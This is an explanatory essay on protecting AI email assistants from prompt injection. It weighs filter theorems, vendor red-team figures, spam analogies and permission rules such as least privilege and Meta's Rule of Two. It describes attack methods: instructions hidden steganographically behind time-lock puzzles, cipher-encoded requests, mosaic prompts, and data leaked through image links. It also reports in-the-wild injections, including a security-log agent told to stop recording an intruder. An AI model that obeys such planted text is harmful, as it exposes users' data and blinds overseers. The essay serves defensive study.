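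The attacker hides an instruction by encrypting it with the puzzle's solution as the key. The puzzle and the encrypted instruction together look like a string of random bits. The attacker then disguises the string as ordinary text by using it to make the random choices in a text generator. Suppose the generator is equally likely to start an email with "Hi" or "Hello", and a random bit decides which. The attacker uses the first bit of the hidden string instead, then uses later bits for later choices. The result reads like any other email from that generator, but anyone who has the generator can recover the bits from the wording.

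The model in the theorem recovers the bits, spends the time needed to solve the puzzle, then decrypts the instruction and follows it. A filter can recover the bits too, but it doesn't have time to solve the puzzle, and without the solution it can't tell the bits from random ones. *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026, conference version) states that the result holds for any definition of harmful behaviour. The result therefore covers an email that gets an assistant to forward a salary file, although the paper mainly discusses users trying to jailbreak a chatbot.

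### What the theorem assumes

Ball and colleagues assume that the filter uses much less computation than the model, as is common in practice because large filters are slow and expensive. They mention Meta's Llama Guard 4, which, at about 12 billion parameters, is much smaller than models like GPT-5. But the formal theorem covers only filters whose running time is below about *t*^ε, for some ε less than 1. If ε were ½ and the puzzle took a trillion steps, the theorem would apply only to filters that run for fewer than about a million steps. It wouldn't apply to a filter that uses a tenth as much computation as the model.

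An operator could also use a filter as powerful as the model. Ball and colleagues reply that the operator might then use the filter in place of the model, and that somebody would have to make sure the filter was safe. This is a good reply if the operator distrusts the model. But the operator of an email assistant may trust the model and distrust only the mail. Paying to run a second copy, without tools, to inspect messages is then reasonable, though the same hostile text could fool both copies.

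The assumption about the model is harder to defend. An ordinary model doesn't search the wording of its prompts for puzzles, so Ball and colleagues had to construct one that does. They argue that an outside body that can't inspect models, such as a regulator, needs a filter that works for all of them, so one counterexample is enough. They also note that weaknesses that looked contrived have led to real losses, such as the theft of more than $60 million in 2016 through a flaw in contracts on the Ethereum blockchain. The first argument is correct for a regulator. For an operator who has chosen a particular model, the theorem applies only if that model behaves like the constructed one.

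A simpler version of the trick works on real models. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) describes how Jaiden Fairoze and colleagues wrote forbidden requests in a cipher that swaps each letter for another, then told the model to decode and answer them. The filters on Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok couldn't decode the requests and passed them on to models that could. This version needs no special model, but the theorem's guarantee doesn't cover it. Text in cipher looks odd, so a filter could block everything it can't read, but it would also block some honest messages.

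The cryptographic assumption is the least controversial. Nobody has proved that repeated squaring has no shortcut for people who don't know the primes, but decades of experience suggest that it has none on ordinary computers. A quantum computer could break this puzzle, but cryptographers have proposed others that might resist one. The possibility that this assumption might be false is a poor reason for an operator to rely on a filter.

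The innocent prompts also have to vary enough to carry the hidden bits. Free-form email easily meets this condition, but a form with three fixed choices doesn't.

For the constructed model, the theorem shows that attacks exist and that an attacker can generate hostile prompts about as fast as innocent ones. It establishes neither for the models that operators use. Quanta Magazine's statement that the results should hold for any filter-based system and any future technology is too strong, because the theorem proves only that some model defeats every fast filter.

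### Stronger filters and filters on output

Theorems 2 to 4 in the 2025 version extend the result to more powerful filters and to filters on the model's output. In the table, "any efficient filter" means any filter whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the cryptographic key, which includes practically any useful program.

| Theorem | Situation | Filters that fail | Cryptographic assumption |
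|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anyone can write the hidden instruction | Input filters much faster than the model | Time-lock puzzles |
| 2 | The attacker and the model share a secret key | Any efficient input filter | One-way functions |
| 3 | The attacker uses a public key, and the model has the matching private key | Any efficient input filter | Public-key encryption |
| 4 | The model hides something harmful in its output | Any efficient output filter, even one slower than the model | Time-lock puzzles |

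Theorems 2 and 3 remove the objection that an operator could simply use a bigger filter. But they apply only if the model cooperates with the attacker, for example because someone planted a key in it during training. They are a reason to worry about where a model came from, but they add little when a model that isn't cooperating with the attacker receives a hostile email.

Theorem 4 requires a specially constructed measure of harm as well as a constructed model. It covers cases where harm is hard to recognise, such as a complicated business plan with a damaging detail. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that output filters are trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise. A tool call that sends a file to an address outside the user's contacts is easy to recognise, so the theorem does not rule out a filter that checks recipients.

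*The Defense Trilemma* (2026) presents a geometric argument against filters that rewrite suspicious text instead of blocking it. It assumes that similar prompts lead to similar rewrites and that safe prompts pass through unchanged. Since there are safe prompts arbitrarily close to the edge of the safe region, a prompt exactly on the edge must also pass through unchanged. Under further conditions, some unsafe prompts beyond the edge remain unsafe after rewriting. The argument doesn't apply to a filter that blocks messages above a certain score, because two nearly identical messages can get opposite verdicts.

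### Judging what a text will do

In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argue from the theory of computation that filters can't reliably judge meaning. They studied the restrictions a provider puts on what users may ask a model and what it may answer. A semantic restriction concerns what a text means, such as whether it explains how to commit a crime, while a syntactic one concerns its form, such as whether it contains a banned word.

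The argument about meaning relies on Rice's theorem (1953), which states that no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program's behavior has a given non-trivial property. Since a prompt can contain a program, no filter can always tell whether a prompt is harmful.

A filter can face a program that it will misjudge whether it approves or blocks it. Suppose an email contains a program that runs a copy of the filter on the program's own text, then mails out the salary file only if the filter approves. If the filter approves the program, the program steals the file. If the filter blocks the program, it has blocked something that would never have sent the file.

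However, an operator may accept the second mistake, blocking harmless programs. Rice's theorem rules out a filter that is always right, but not one that blocks every program it can't verify. Glukhov and colleagues also concede that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, which have finite memory and handle inputs of limited length. The program in the example needs more running time than the filter because it has to run the filter first. As with the time-lock puzzle, a fixed limit on computation leaves a gap only if the agent can do more computation than the filter.

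The theorem implies that every filter makes mistakes, but not that attackers can easily find mistakes they can exploit. It also explains why filters have trouble with procedures. For example, an attacker might send an email instructing an assistant to shift each letter of a string three places and follow the result. A filter has to carry out the procedure to find out what the resulting instruction is.

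Glukhov and colleagues have a separate result for output filters. A user and a model can agree on a code in which a harmless sentence stands for a forbidden one. For a filter without access to the codes the user knows, any sentence it permits could stand for a forbidden one, so a consistent filter on meaning has to permit everything or nothing. They state that this doesn't prove the same for input filters. If a planted instruction tells an email assistant to encode the salary file before sending it, a filter that searches outgoing mail for salary figures would miss them.

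### Harmful requests in harmless parts

Even a filter that judged each text perfectly could miss harm that is spread over several texts. Glukhov and colleagues call this a mosaic prompt. In their example, a user wants a program that secretly records what a victim types. In three separate conversations, the user asks for a company email inviting someone to download an attachment, a function that saves keystrokes to a file, and a function that emails a file to a server. Each request has innocent uses, and the user combines the answers.

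The user has to know how the parts fit together, which limits the attack. Glukhov and colleagues point out that a user could build any forbidden text from single letters, but would have to know the text already. Someone with the necessary knowledge can split a request with almost no effort. Glukhov and colleagues support their argument with constructed examples and don't measure how often the attack succeeds.

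When the target is an agent, the attacker is usually a stranger who doesn't see the model's output, so the agent and its tools have to combine the parts instead. Glukhov and colleagues mention that a model connected to an email service could produce a series of permitted outputs that add up to a forbidden action. For example, a stranger might write in one message that the auditors need the September reference file, write in another that the reference file is the salary list, and give the auditors' address in a third. A filter that checks the messages one at a time may not flag any of them.

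An agent's operator has an advantage over a chatbot's provider, because the three messages may all end up in the same prompt, where a filter can examine them together. Glukhov and colleagues assume that a chatbot's filter can't see the user's other conversations. The advantage shrinks if the assistant saves notes and uses them weeks later. Examining the messages together also doesn't reveal whether the auditors are real, because a request's legitimacy can depend on facts outside the text.

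Glukhov and colleagues did describe a kind of filter that could be complete. The provider approves a short list of templates in advance, such as "[Sender] requests a meeting on [date] about [topic]", and checks that none of them can cause harm. Another model picks the template that best fits each email, and the main model sees only the template, while ordinary software handles the details in the brackets. A planted order to forward the salary file has no template, so it never reaches the main model. The filter also blocks harmless requests that have no template, such as a landlord asking a tenant to leave a key with the neighbour.

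## The case for filters as one part of security

Supporters of input filters can accept that no filter stops every attack. They argue that a filter still makes attacks harder and often warns the operator while an attacker is still practising. They expect it to be part of a layered defence, in which an operator combines several imperfect barriers with limits on the number of attempts, and repairs a barrier when an attack gets past it.

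### Raising the cost of an attack

Without a filter, even a very simple attack can succeed. Gibney's *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run* describes a laboratory test of an email summariser with no protection. The security company Forcepoint put an instruction in an email and hid it from human readers with ordinary web formatting. The hidden instruction took over the summary in every run.

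Filters work best against crude attacks. Ramakrishnan and Balaji (2025), in *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks*, tried 847 prepared attacks on systems that retrieve documents for a language model. A filter on the retrieved text cut the success rate of the simplest attacks by 78%, but of the most sophisticated by only 42%. Adding warnings to the prompt and a check on the model's reply brought the overall success rate down to 8.7%, compared with 73.2% without any defence. The attacks were fixed in advance and the models are about three years old, so these percentages are weak evidence about current agents. The full defence also flagged 5.7% of harmless documents.

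A skilled attacker can rewrite a blocked message and try again, but may lose an account with each blocked attempt. Suppose a filter misses each attempt with probability *p*, and the provider closes the attacker's account after a blocked attempt with probability *a*. If the attempts are independent, the attacker needs on average 1/*p* attempts to succeed once, and loses *a*(1 − *p*)/*p* accounts in the process. With a 1% miss rate and a provider that closes the account after one blocked attempt in ten, the attacker loses about ten accounts. If a new account costs $20, the first success costs about $200. With a 0.1% miss rate, it costs about $2,000.

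This is a good reply to Willison's claim that 99% is a failing grade, because blocking 99.9% of attempts instead of 99% makes a successful attack ten times as expensive. That would make the attack unprofitable for someone who hopes to earn a hundred dollars from it, though $2,000 is still a low price for a large company's salary file. An attacker who learns from failed attempts spends less. A stranger who only sends emails has no account to lose, but usually needs one to practise on the same product first.

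In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic points out that real attackers typically don't know how their target is set up, and that repeated attempts make detection more likely. This favours filters that a provider runs on its own servers, where the provider can see people practising attacks.

A filter's log can also serve as an alarm. Ramakrishnan and Balaji recommend logging how often each defence activates, since a sudden increase may mean an attack is under way. If the email assistant's filter blocks forty versions of a request for the salary file in one afternoon, the operator can stop the assistant from sending mail before another arrives. A rule that restricts whom the assistant can email can raise an alarm too, but only after a message has deceived the model.

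*Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes how Google repairs the defences around Gemini in products such as Gmail and Docs. Google collects new attacks from its own testers, automated attackers, outside researchers who earn rewards, and public reports. Its staff reproduce each attack and add it to a catalogue, and a program generates variants of it. Google retrains its classifiers on some variants and tests them on others. In an emergency, engineers can block a text pattern by changing a central configuration, which is faster than retraining a model.

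Fixing filters quickly matters because an attacker can reuse a message that works. If a message earns its sender 50 cents per inbox and reaches 1,000 inboxes an hour, it earns $500 if the fix takes an hour and $84,000 if it takes a week. Gavish gives no success rates, so outsiders can't tell how well Google's routine works. Retraining can also make agents less secure. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports that training on more injections left agents easier to hijack, and that a large collection of attacks may be the same one repeated.

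### Lessons from spam and malware

Spam filters keep email usable even though they don't catch everything. In *Spamalytics*, Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008) measured how little spammers earn per message. They infiltrated a network of hijacked computers and changed its advertisements to point to an imitation pharmacy, which recorded attempted purchases without taking any money. Almost 350 million messages led to 28 attempted purchases, or one for every 12.5 million. With returns this low, spammers are sensitive to costs, and a filter that halves the number of messages people see roughly halves their income.

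Malware filtering is a closer comparison, because a malicious program can do lasting damage. In the 1980s, the computer scientist Fred Cohen proved that no program can recognise every computer virus without error. Companies still built useful antivirus software. When a company finds a new malicious program on one customer's machine, it can send a description to all its other customers, so the author has to keep changing the program.

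Criminals adapted to antivirus software by testing their programs on Scan4You, a service that checked them against dozens of antivirus products without alerting the makers. A US jury convicted one of its operators in 2018. Criminals paid for the service because antivirus software was costing them money. The service also let them learn in advance which programs would get through, and an attacker with a private copy of an injection filter can do the same.

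The comparison with spam is too favourable to injection filters. A person who receives spam usually deletes it, whereas an agent may act on an injection before anyone notices. A spammer has to reach millions of people, so a mail provider can recognise the sender or the repeated text, but someone who wants one company's salary file may send a single message that has never been sent before. Spam also has to advertise something, while an injection can look like a normal office request.

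Antivirus software also has an advantage because the operating system restricts what an undetected program can do. The system may, for instance, prevent one user's programs from accessing another user's files. An email assistant has no such protection unless the operator adds it.

### What developers measured in 2026

Anthropic publishes the most detailed figures. Many of its products use probes, input filters that inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it. A setting called auto mode combines the probes with a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls. The table shows results from the Opus 5 system card for two models with extended reasoning. The coding and computer-use tests used only probes as safeguards, while the browser test used auto mode.

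| Agent | Attempts per scenario | Model | Successful attempts without safeguards | Successful attempts with safeguards | Scenarios with a success, without safeguards | Scenarios with a success, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 2.09% | 23 of 40 | 15 of 40 |
| Coding | 200 | Opus 5 | 0.56% | 0.18% | 13 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Computer use | 200 | Opus 4.8 | 7.14% | 5.11% | 7 of 14 | 8 of 14 |
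| Computer use | 200 | Opus 5 | 0.54% | 0.25% | 1 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| Browser | 10 | Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 0.08% | 81 of 129 | 1 of 129 |
| Browser | 10 | Opus 5 | 3.70% | 0% | 11 of 129 | 0 of 129 |

The browser test, in which professional testers wrote the attacks, gives the best support for layered defence. Without safeguards, about 406 of 1,290 attempts succeeded against Opus 4.8, and with auto mode only one did. For Claude Mythos 5, the rate fell from 29.7% to zero. The probes alone helped much less in the other two tests. The check on tool calls plausibly explains the larger drop in the browser test, since a program can often recognise a dangerous action more easily than a hostile sentence, but the tests differ too much to show this.

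Anthropic says the two layers fail independently because one examines incoming data and the other outgoing actions, but confirming this requires counting the messages that both miss. No attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 1,290 attempts, which would put the true success rate below about 0.2% if all the attempts were independent. But attempts within a scenario resemble each other, and counting only the 129 scenarios raises that limit to about 2.3%.

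In the computer-use test, an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan practised directly on the test cases. In the coding test, it practised on the same scenarios but against earlier models, before Anthropic used it on newer ones. Jain and colleagues found that attacks often fail on models they weren't written for, so Opus 5's low rate of successful attacks in the coding test may partly reflect an attacker trained on other models. But Anthropic gave the attackers in both tests more attempts and more information about their targets than most criminals would have.

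Attack success rates have fallen quickly. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* gives a hijacking rate of 50.7% without safeguards for Sonnet 4.6, an earlier model, in the browser test. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported that an attacker with 200 attempts succeeded against Opus 4.6 on a graphical interface 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% of the time with them. Better filters also helped without a change of model. Anthropic reported in figures published with Opus 4.5 that an adaptive attacker with 100 attempts per browser environment succeeded in 8.0% of attacks on the bare model, 7.6% with the old safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones.

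Newer models aren't always harder to deceive. Mythos Preview's unprotected rate in the browser test was 5.9%, well below that of the later Mythos 5. An operator who relies only on the model's training could therefore lose protection by upgrading. A filter outside the model can reduce that risk, as it did for Mythos 5.

Anthropic also compares its models with other companies' models on 1,130 fixed attacks from a Gray Swan contest. An attacker given 15 attempts succeeds 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark. Schneier's 20.0% figure for GPT-5.6 Sol comes from the same test, where the rate for Luna, another version of GPT-5.6, is 43.9%. Anthropic tested its own models without added safeguards, while the other companies' public services may have included some, so the comparison doesn't obviously favour Anthropic. But the organisers selected attacks that worked on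 many models, and nobody revised them for the models in this comparison. In September 2026, Anthropic called Claude Fable 5.1 its most robust model on this benchmark.

OpenAI and Google have published less that an operator could use. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI's April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5 covers injection in a single section, a static test of known attacks against connectors, which link the model to outside services. From Google, the swarm experiment by Kurakin and colleagues is more informative than Gavish's post, although most of it tested models without their outer defences.

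None of the three companies has claimed to have solved the problem. Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use*, published alongside Opus 4.5, calls prompt injection "far from a solved problem". Gavish writes that a company can't solve it and move on. The Decoder reports that OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that injection might never be fully solved.

A test with ten attempts per scenario is too small to support The Decoder's headline, which suggested that Opus 5 may have solved injection in browsers. In the same month, Constantin (2026) reported in *AI agent security* that four research teams had broken AI agents within ten days, including Anthropic's browser extension, Claude for Chrome.

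### Anthropic's constitutional classifiers

The best-documented strong filters protect against jailbreaks. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the first version of Anthropic's filters, which aims to stop users from getting a model's help with chemical, biological and similar weapons. The researchers started with a "constitution", a list of the kinds of content to allow and forbid. They used a language model to generate examples of both kinds, then varied the examples by translating them, rewording them and applying known jailbreaking techniques. They then trained one classifier to check the user's input and another to check the model's reply as it appears, so that the second can stop a reply partway through.

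People spent an estimated 3,000 hours attacking a prototype filter without finding a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get detailed answers to most of the forbidden questions. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests and was expensive to run. A later, more practical version reduced the success rate of 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%, while refusing an additional 0.38% of ordinary requests and adding 23.7% to the cost of running the model. When Anthropic invited the public to attack such a system in February 2025, four participants got it to answer all eight forbidden questions within about a week, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

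The 2026 successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues), greatly reduced the computation the filter needs. It introduced a classifier that reads the reply together with the conversation that led to it, because a reply can look harmless on its own. A small classifier screens every conversation and passes only suspicious ones to a large classifier, which would take a lot of computation to run on all of them. The researchers also used probes that read the internal calculations the model already performs. The resulting system needed a fortieth of the computation of their baseline classifier and refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic. In more than 1,700 hours of attacks, nobody got it to answer all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would.

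Anthropic also uses classifiers to stop its models from helping with hacking. Before Anthropic released Fable 5.1, the company Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours attacking it and sent more than 6,500 requests. Trajectory Labs found no universal jailbreak and got no complete attack program from Fable 5.1 alone. In four sessions, however, its testers obtained a complete attack program by dividing the task into requests that looked harmless and getting a weaker model to help combine the results. This method is the mosaic prompt that Glukhov and colleagues described. Anthropic doesn't expect these classifiers to be perfectly robust.

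These results show that a probabilistic filter can withstand thousands of hours of skilled attack while refusing very few honest requests. They don't carry over directly to the email assistant, because its threat model is different. A person who wants to make a weapon needs correct answers to many questions, so a jailbreak that works once may not be of much use, but someone stealing a salary file needs to succeed only once. The classifiers also look for a narrow range of forbidden subjects, which an injection need not mention. Anthropic can close a jailbreaker's account, but a stranger doesn't need an Anthropic account to email the assistant.

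### Attacks outside the laboratory

Filters may already be good enough if they only have to stop the attacks that people actually make. In April 2026, Google published the results of a search for injections in Common Crawl, a web archive with monthly snapshots of two to three billion pages. Google searched for familiar phrases, such as orders to ignore earlier instructions. It then used Gemini to judge whether each passage was out of place on its page, and reviewers checked the results by hand. Most of the initial matches came from harmless articles about prompt injection.

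Many of the real injections were pranks or attempts to influence summaries. Some website owners wanted assistants to promote their business, and one tried to trap agents on a page that never finished loading. Google found a small number of injections that aimed to steal data and several that told agents to delete all the files on the user's machine. It thought the deletion attempts were unlikely to succeed, and it saw no significant use of the advanced methods researchers published in 2025. Malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google did not publish the underlying counts.

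Sewani, in *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, describes injections that Forcepoint found by searching live websites for similar phrases. One gave step-by-step instructions for a $5,000 PayPal payment, and another told coding assistants to delete what looked like a backup folder. Less threatening ones asked for a poem about corn or told agents to put the word "cows" in their summaries. Sewani infers from shared wording that organised attackers are using common tools, but people copying a joke would also produce shared wording. He reports no case of an agent obeying any of the ten.

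There are some signs of more serious activity. In Clubic's *Une phrase cachée dans un mail suffit à manipuler une IA*, Adrien Merveille of the security company Check Point describes a company that used AI agents to search its security logs for attacks. Intruders used a free-text field in their web requests to tell the agent to stop recording traffic from their address for ten minutes. According to Merveille, the agent complied and the intrusion went unnoticed. The article doesn't name the company, so the story is hard to verify.

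Criminals can also buy tools. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* reports that sellers on closed forums advertise products for indirect prompt injection and discuss hiding injections in calendar invitations. Cybersecurity Dive gives a price of $150 a month. These advertisements weaken the argument that filters stop unskilled attackers, though they don't prove that the products work. If they work, people who can't write an injection that gets past a filter can rent one, and the seller can spread the development cost over many customers.

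Security companies' statistics are harder to interpret. SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026) relays a Check Point report that detections of indirect injection rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, to nearly 1% of the prompts the company observed. More attacks could explain this, but so could more agents or a more sensitive detector. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* reports that Ox Security examined agent skills, which are packages of instructions that users add to an agent, and found injection or similar manipulation in 26% of those it had flagged. Because the flagged skills already looked suspicious, this figure doesn't show how common the problem is among all skills.

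### What a low rate of attacks shows

Google's results are good evidence that crude injections were more common than advanced ones on the pages it searched. They are weaker evidence about advanced attacks in general, because a search for well-known phrases mostly finds crude attacks. In experiments by Nasr and colleagues, many texts that passed the classifiers contained no such phrase. Common Crawl also leaves out what strangers send to private inboxes and most social media.

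A more basic difficulty is that attackers, unlike accidents, respond to opportunity. An attack that costs $1 per target and succeeds once in a thousand attempts is profitable only if a success is worth more than $1,000. Few attackers could make that much from an agent that only summarises web pages. Once agents can make payments, the same attack may be worth carrying out, even if the filters work as well as before.

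Google now expects more attacks, and more sophisticated ones, because agents have become more capable and attackers can use AI to automate their work. It says activity has been low partly because older AI systems often failed to carry out malicious actions even after an attacker had deceived them. Memory poisoning, where an attacker plants false information that an assistant stores and uses in later sessions, may be at an earlier stage. In November 2026, a threat analyst told IT Pro, for its article *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, that researchers still account for most demonstrations.

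An operator can therefore use the current rate to decide which attacks need attention this month. But the rate is a poor guide to whether the assistant should get a new permission, because the permission may attract attackers. A low rate is also a poor reason to remove a filter, since the filter may be keeping it low.

### When a filter is enough for the email assistant

The protection an assistant needs depends on its permissions. For each permission, the operator has to consider the worst thing a hostile message could cause, who would want that to happen, and how many attempts they could make.

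Suppose a company gives the assistant to 1,000 employees, and each receives 20 fixed injections a year from people who send the same texts to everyone. If 0.2% of these succeed, which is the single-attempt rate for Opus 5 on the contest attacks, the company should expect about 40 successes a year. It could tolerate 40 wrong calendar entries, but probably not 40 stolen files.

A persistent attacker is more dangerous to any one person. In Anthropic's coding test, with the probes on, an attacker with 200 attempts against Opus 5 succeeded at least once in 4 of 40 scenarios. The email assistant might do better or worse, but a one-in-ten chance of losing the salary file would be far too high.

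| What the assistant can do | Worst likely loss | Against someone who sends one fixed text | Against someone who practises on the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise mail, with no other tools | A misleading summary | A filter is enough | A filter is enough if the user checks any request for money |
| Add and move calendar entries | Missed meetings, which the user can usually rearrange | A filter is enough | A filter is enough if the software limits the number of changes |
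| Open private files and send mail to anyone | Permanent loss of confidential data | A filter is enough only if the operator can bear an occasional theft | A filter is not enough |

The case for using a filter to protect private files could be stronger if very few people can reach the assistant. An operator might let it read only messages from thirty colleagues, and suspend any account that sends a suspicious one. There would then be few attempts to get past the filter, mostly by people who could lose their jobs for trying. But the operator would also have to keep out text that colleagues pass on from outside, because a customer's complaint forwarded by an employee may contain an injection.

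## Limiting what a deceived agent can do

An operator can work out how much harm a hostile message could do without knowing how often such messages get past a filter. They assume that the attacker controls the model's output, so the only remaining limits are in the software that carries out the model's tool calls.

Let *P* be the set of permissions this software grants the agent, and let *C*(*P*) be the loss from the worst series of tool calls that *P* allows. Since nobody knows how often the best possible hostile message would get past a filter, the cautious assumption is that it always does. Even then, the loss is at most *C*(*P*). Removing a permission can't increase *C*(*P*), because it doesn't allow any new series of calls.

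For the email assistant, *C*(*P*) is large. The attacker could send every message and private file to an outside address, then write to all the user's contacts in the user's name. David C describes the impact of prompt injection in the same way, as the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to the agent's tools. This is far too pessimistic as a forecast, since current models ignore most planted instructions, but the operator can use it to judge how bad a single successful attack could be.

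OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies, recommends finding an agent's "maximum completed effect", the most serious outcome the agent can produce before someone or something else has to make an independent decision. Suppose an agent reads customers' records and drafts replies, and an employee approves each reply before it goes out. The approval limits what the agent can send, but the agent has already read the records and may be able to leak them another way.

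### Least privilege

Long before agents existed, engineers had to limit the damage a program could do because many people shared the same computer. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder recommended giving every program and user only "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job", mainly because this limits the damage from an accident or error. It also leaves fewer programs to examine when somebody misuses a permission.

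Saltzer and Schroeder distinguished accident prevention from security. They wrote that it would be wrong to claim any security for the many commercial systems of the time that had features to prevent mistakes but couldn't stop a determined user from reading everything on the machine.

Several other principles in "The Protection of Information in Computer Systems" also apply to agents. Software should refuse an action unless a rule permits it, because users soon complain when a harmless action is blocked, but nobody may notice that a dangerous one is allowed until an attacker uses it. The software should also check every access, which for an agent means every tool call, however late in the session. Where possible, a sensitive action should need two keys held by different people or programs, so that deceiving one of them isn't enough.

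Least privilege is harder to apply to an agent than to an ordinary program. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) compares agents with Android apps. An app does a fixed set of jobs, so its developer can list the permissions it needs and others can check the list against the code. An agent has no fixed program, and the only description of its job may be a sentence from a user who knows nothing about security. Agents therefore typically have access to all their tools all the time.

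In one of their examples, a user tells a browsing agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a service for managing software projects, that the work is done. The agent only needs permission to open that issue and write in its comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent needs different permissions. Starting a new session with new permissions is safe but loses the earlier conversation. Keeping the old session means choosing new permissions when the prompt already contains untrusted content.

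Progent, one attempt to automate the choice, checks each tool call against rules about which actions are permitted and under what conditions. Christodorescu and colleagues report that in one case it cut the attack success rate on benchmarks from 41.2% to 2.2%. People can write Progent's rules by hand, or a language model can generate and update them for each task. Software enforces the rules the same way in both cases, but a model may write rules that permit too much.

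### The confused deputy

A program with few permissions can still do harm if it uses them for the wrong person. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a case from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Customers could run a compiler, which translates programs into a form the machine can execute, and name a file for its debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics in a file in its own directory, so the operating system let it write to any file there.

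The directory also contained the company's billing records. A customer learned the name of the billing file and told the compiler to write the debugging output there. The customer had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the records.

Hardy explains why an extra check in the compiler would have been a poor fix. The compiler couldn't reject all files in other directories, because customers had good reasons to name them. It couldn't reject all files in its own directory either, because someone with legitimate access might want output there. A list of sensitive files would have needed updating whenever the company added one. The compiler had permissions from both the customer and the company, and no way to specify which to use.

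Tymshare first added a command for switching between the two sets of permissions, but some programs needed more than two. Hardy preferred to have the customer pass a capability to the compiler along with the request. In this older sense, a capability is an unforgeable ticket that identifies a file and permits its holder to use it. The compiler would hold one ticket for the statistics file and use the customer's ticket for the debugging output. The customer couldn't supply a ticket for the billing file, so the attack would fail even if the compiler didn't check file names.

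This cure works because the compiler's code determines which ticket goes with which job. In an email assistant, the model makes that choice after reading the mail. If the user gives the assistant one ticket for the salary file and another for sending mail, a stranger who has neither only needs to send an email that persuades the model to use the user's. This is why David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and argues that developers can fix the classical confused deputy but not this one.

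Tickets can still reduce the damage if ordinary software decides which ones to give the assistant. If the user asks for a summary of the morning's mail, the software could give the assistant a ticket for reading five messages. If the user asks the assistant to send the salary file to the accountants, the software could give it a ticket for sending that file to that address. The assistant might still misuse the ticket, for example by adding a false statement to the message, but it couldn't send the file to anyone else.

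### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Many users connect tools to an agent themselves and can't redesign its permission system. Willison advises them never to combine access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally in one agent. An attacker can steal data through an agent that has all three, a combination he calls the lethal trifecta.

The combination can be hard to notice. An agent without permission to send mail can still leak stolen data by putting it in a web address, then loading an image from that address or offering it to the user as a link. One tool can also supply all three parts. GitHub's official connector let an agent read public reports that anyone could file, open private code, and publish proposed changes. When researchers have found such flaws in commercial products, the companies have usually fixed them by blocking the route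 through which data could leave.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on Willison's idea and on a rule that the Chromium browser's developers use for risky code. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these properties:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

"Changing state" means altering something that lasts, such as a file, a booking or a bank balance. If a task needs all three properties and the agent can't start a new session, the agent has to be supervised by a person or checked in another reliable way. The agent can also switch from one set of properties to another during a session. For example, it might browse the web with properties A and C, then permanently lose its outside connection before opening internal systems.

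| | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent reads | Untrusted content | Untrustworthy inputs |
| What it can reach | Private data | Private data or sensitive systems |
| What it can do | Send data out | Send data out or change state |
| What the rule forbids | All three together | All three together without supervision |
| Main harm covered | Theft of data | Theft of data and harmful actions |

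Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed the addition of changing state, because the trifecta covers only data theft. An agent that tidies a folder can do harm without stealing anything. It reads documents from strangers and can delete files, but it has no network connection to send anything over. A stranger plants a line in one document saying that all the others are out of date, and the agent deletes them.

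This agent passes the trifecta test because it cannot send data out. Under the Rule of Two, it has properties A and C, so it needs supervision if it also has B, meaning that the folder is private or part of a sensitive system. If the operator thinks the folder is neither, perhaps because everything in it is public, the agent can run unsupervised under the rule, even though the stranger can still destroy a year's work.

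Willison noticed this gap soon after praising the rule. Posting as simonw (2025) on the forum Hacker News, he objected that Meta's diagram labelled the combination of A and C "safe", although it could do harm without any private data. Meta accepted the objection and changed the label. The rule also works better if operators count a system as sensitive whenever losing it would cause harm, even if its contents are not secret.

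Even then, a combination of two properties can be dangerous. Meta warns that the rule doesn't cover an agent's own mistakes or less serious results of injection, such as false statements in a summary, and that developers still need least privilege. The rule is a quick way to spot the worst combinations. Working out *C*(*P*) takes longer, but it would show directly that the folder is in danger.

### Permissions that depend on who wrote the text

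A stricter rule, from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista, is that when a model processes text from someone, its permissions should drop to that person's. David C recommends the rule as "attractively simple" and applies it to email. An operator wouldn't give a random outsider access to privileged tools, so a model reading that outsider's mail shouldn't have it either.

If the user has permissions *P*₀ and the prompt contains text from *n* other people with permissions *P*₁ to *P*ₙ, the agent may do only what all of them may do:

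*P*₀ ∩ *P*₁ ∩ … ∩ *P*ₙ.

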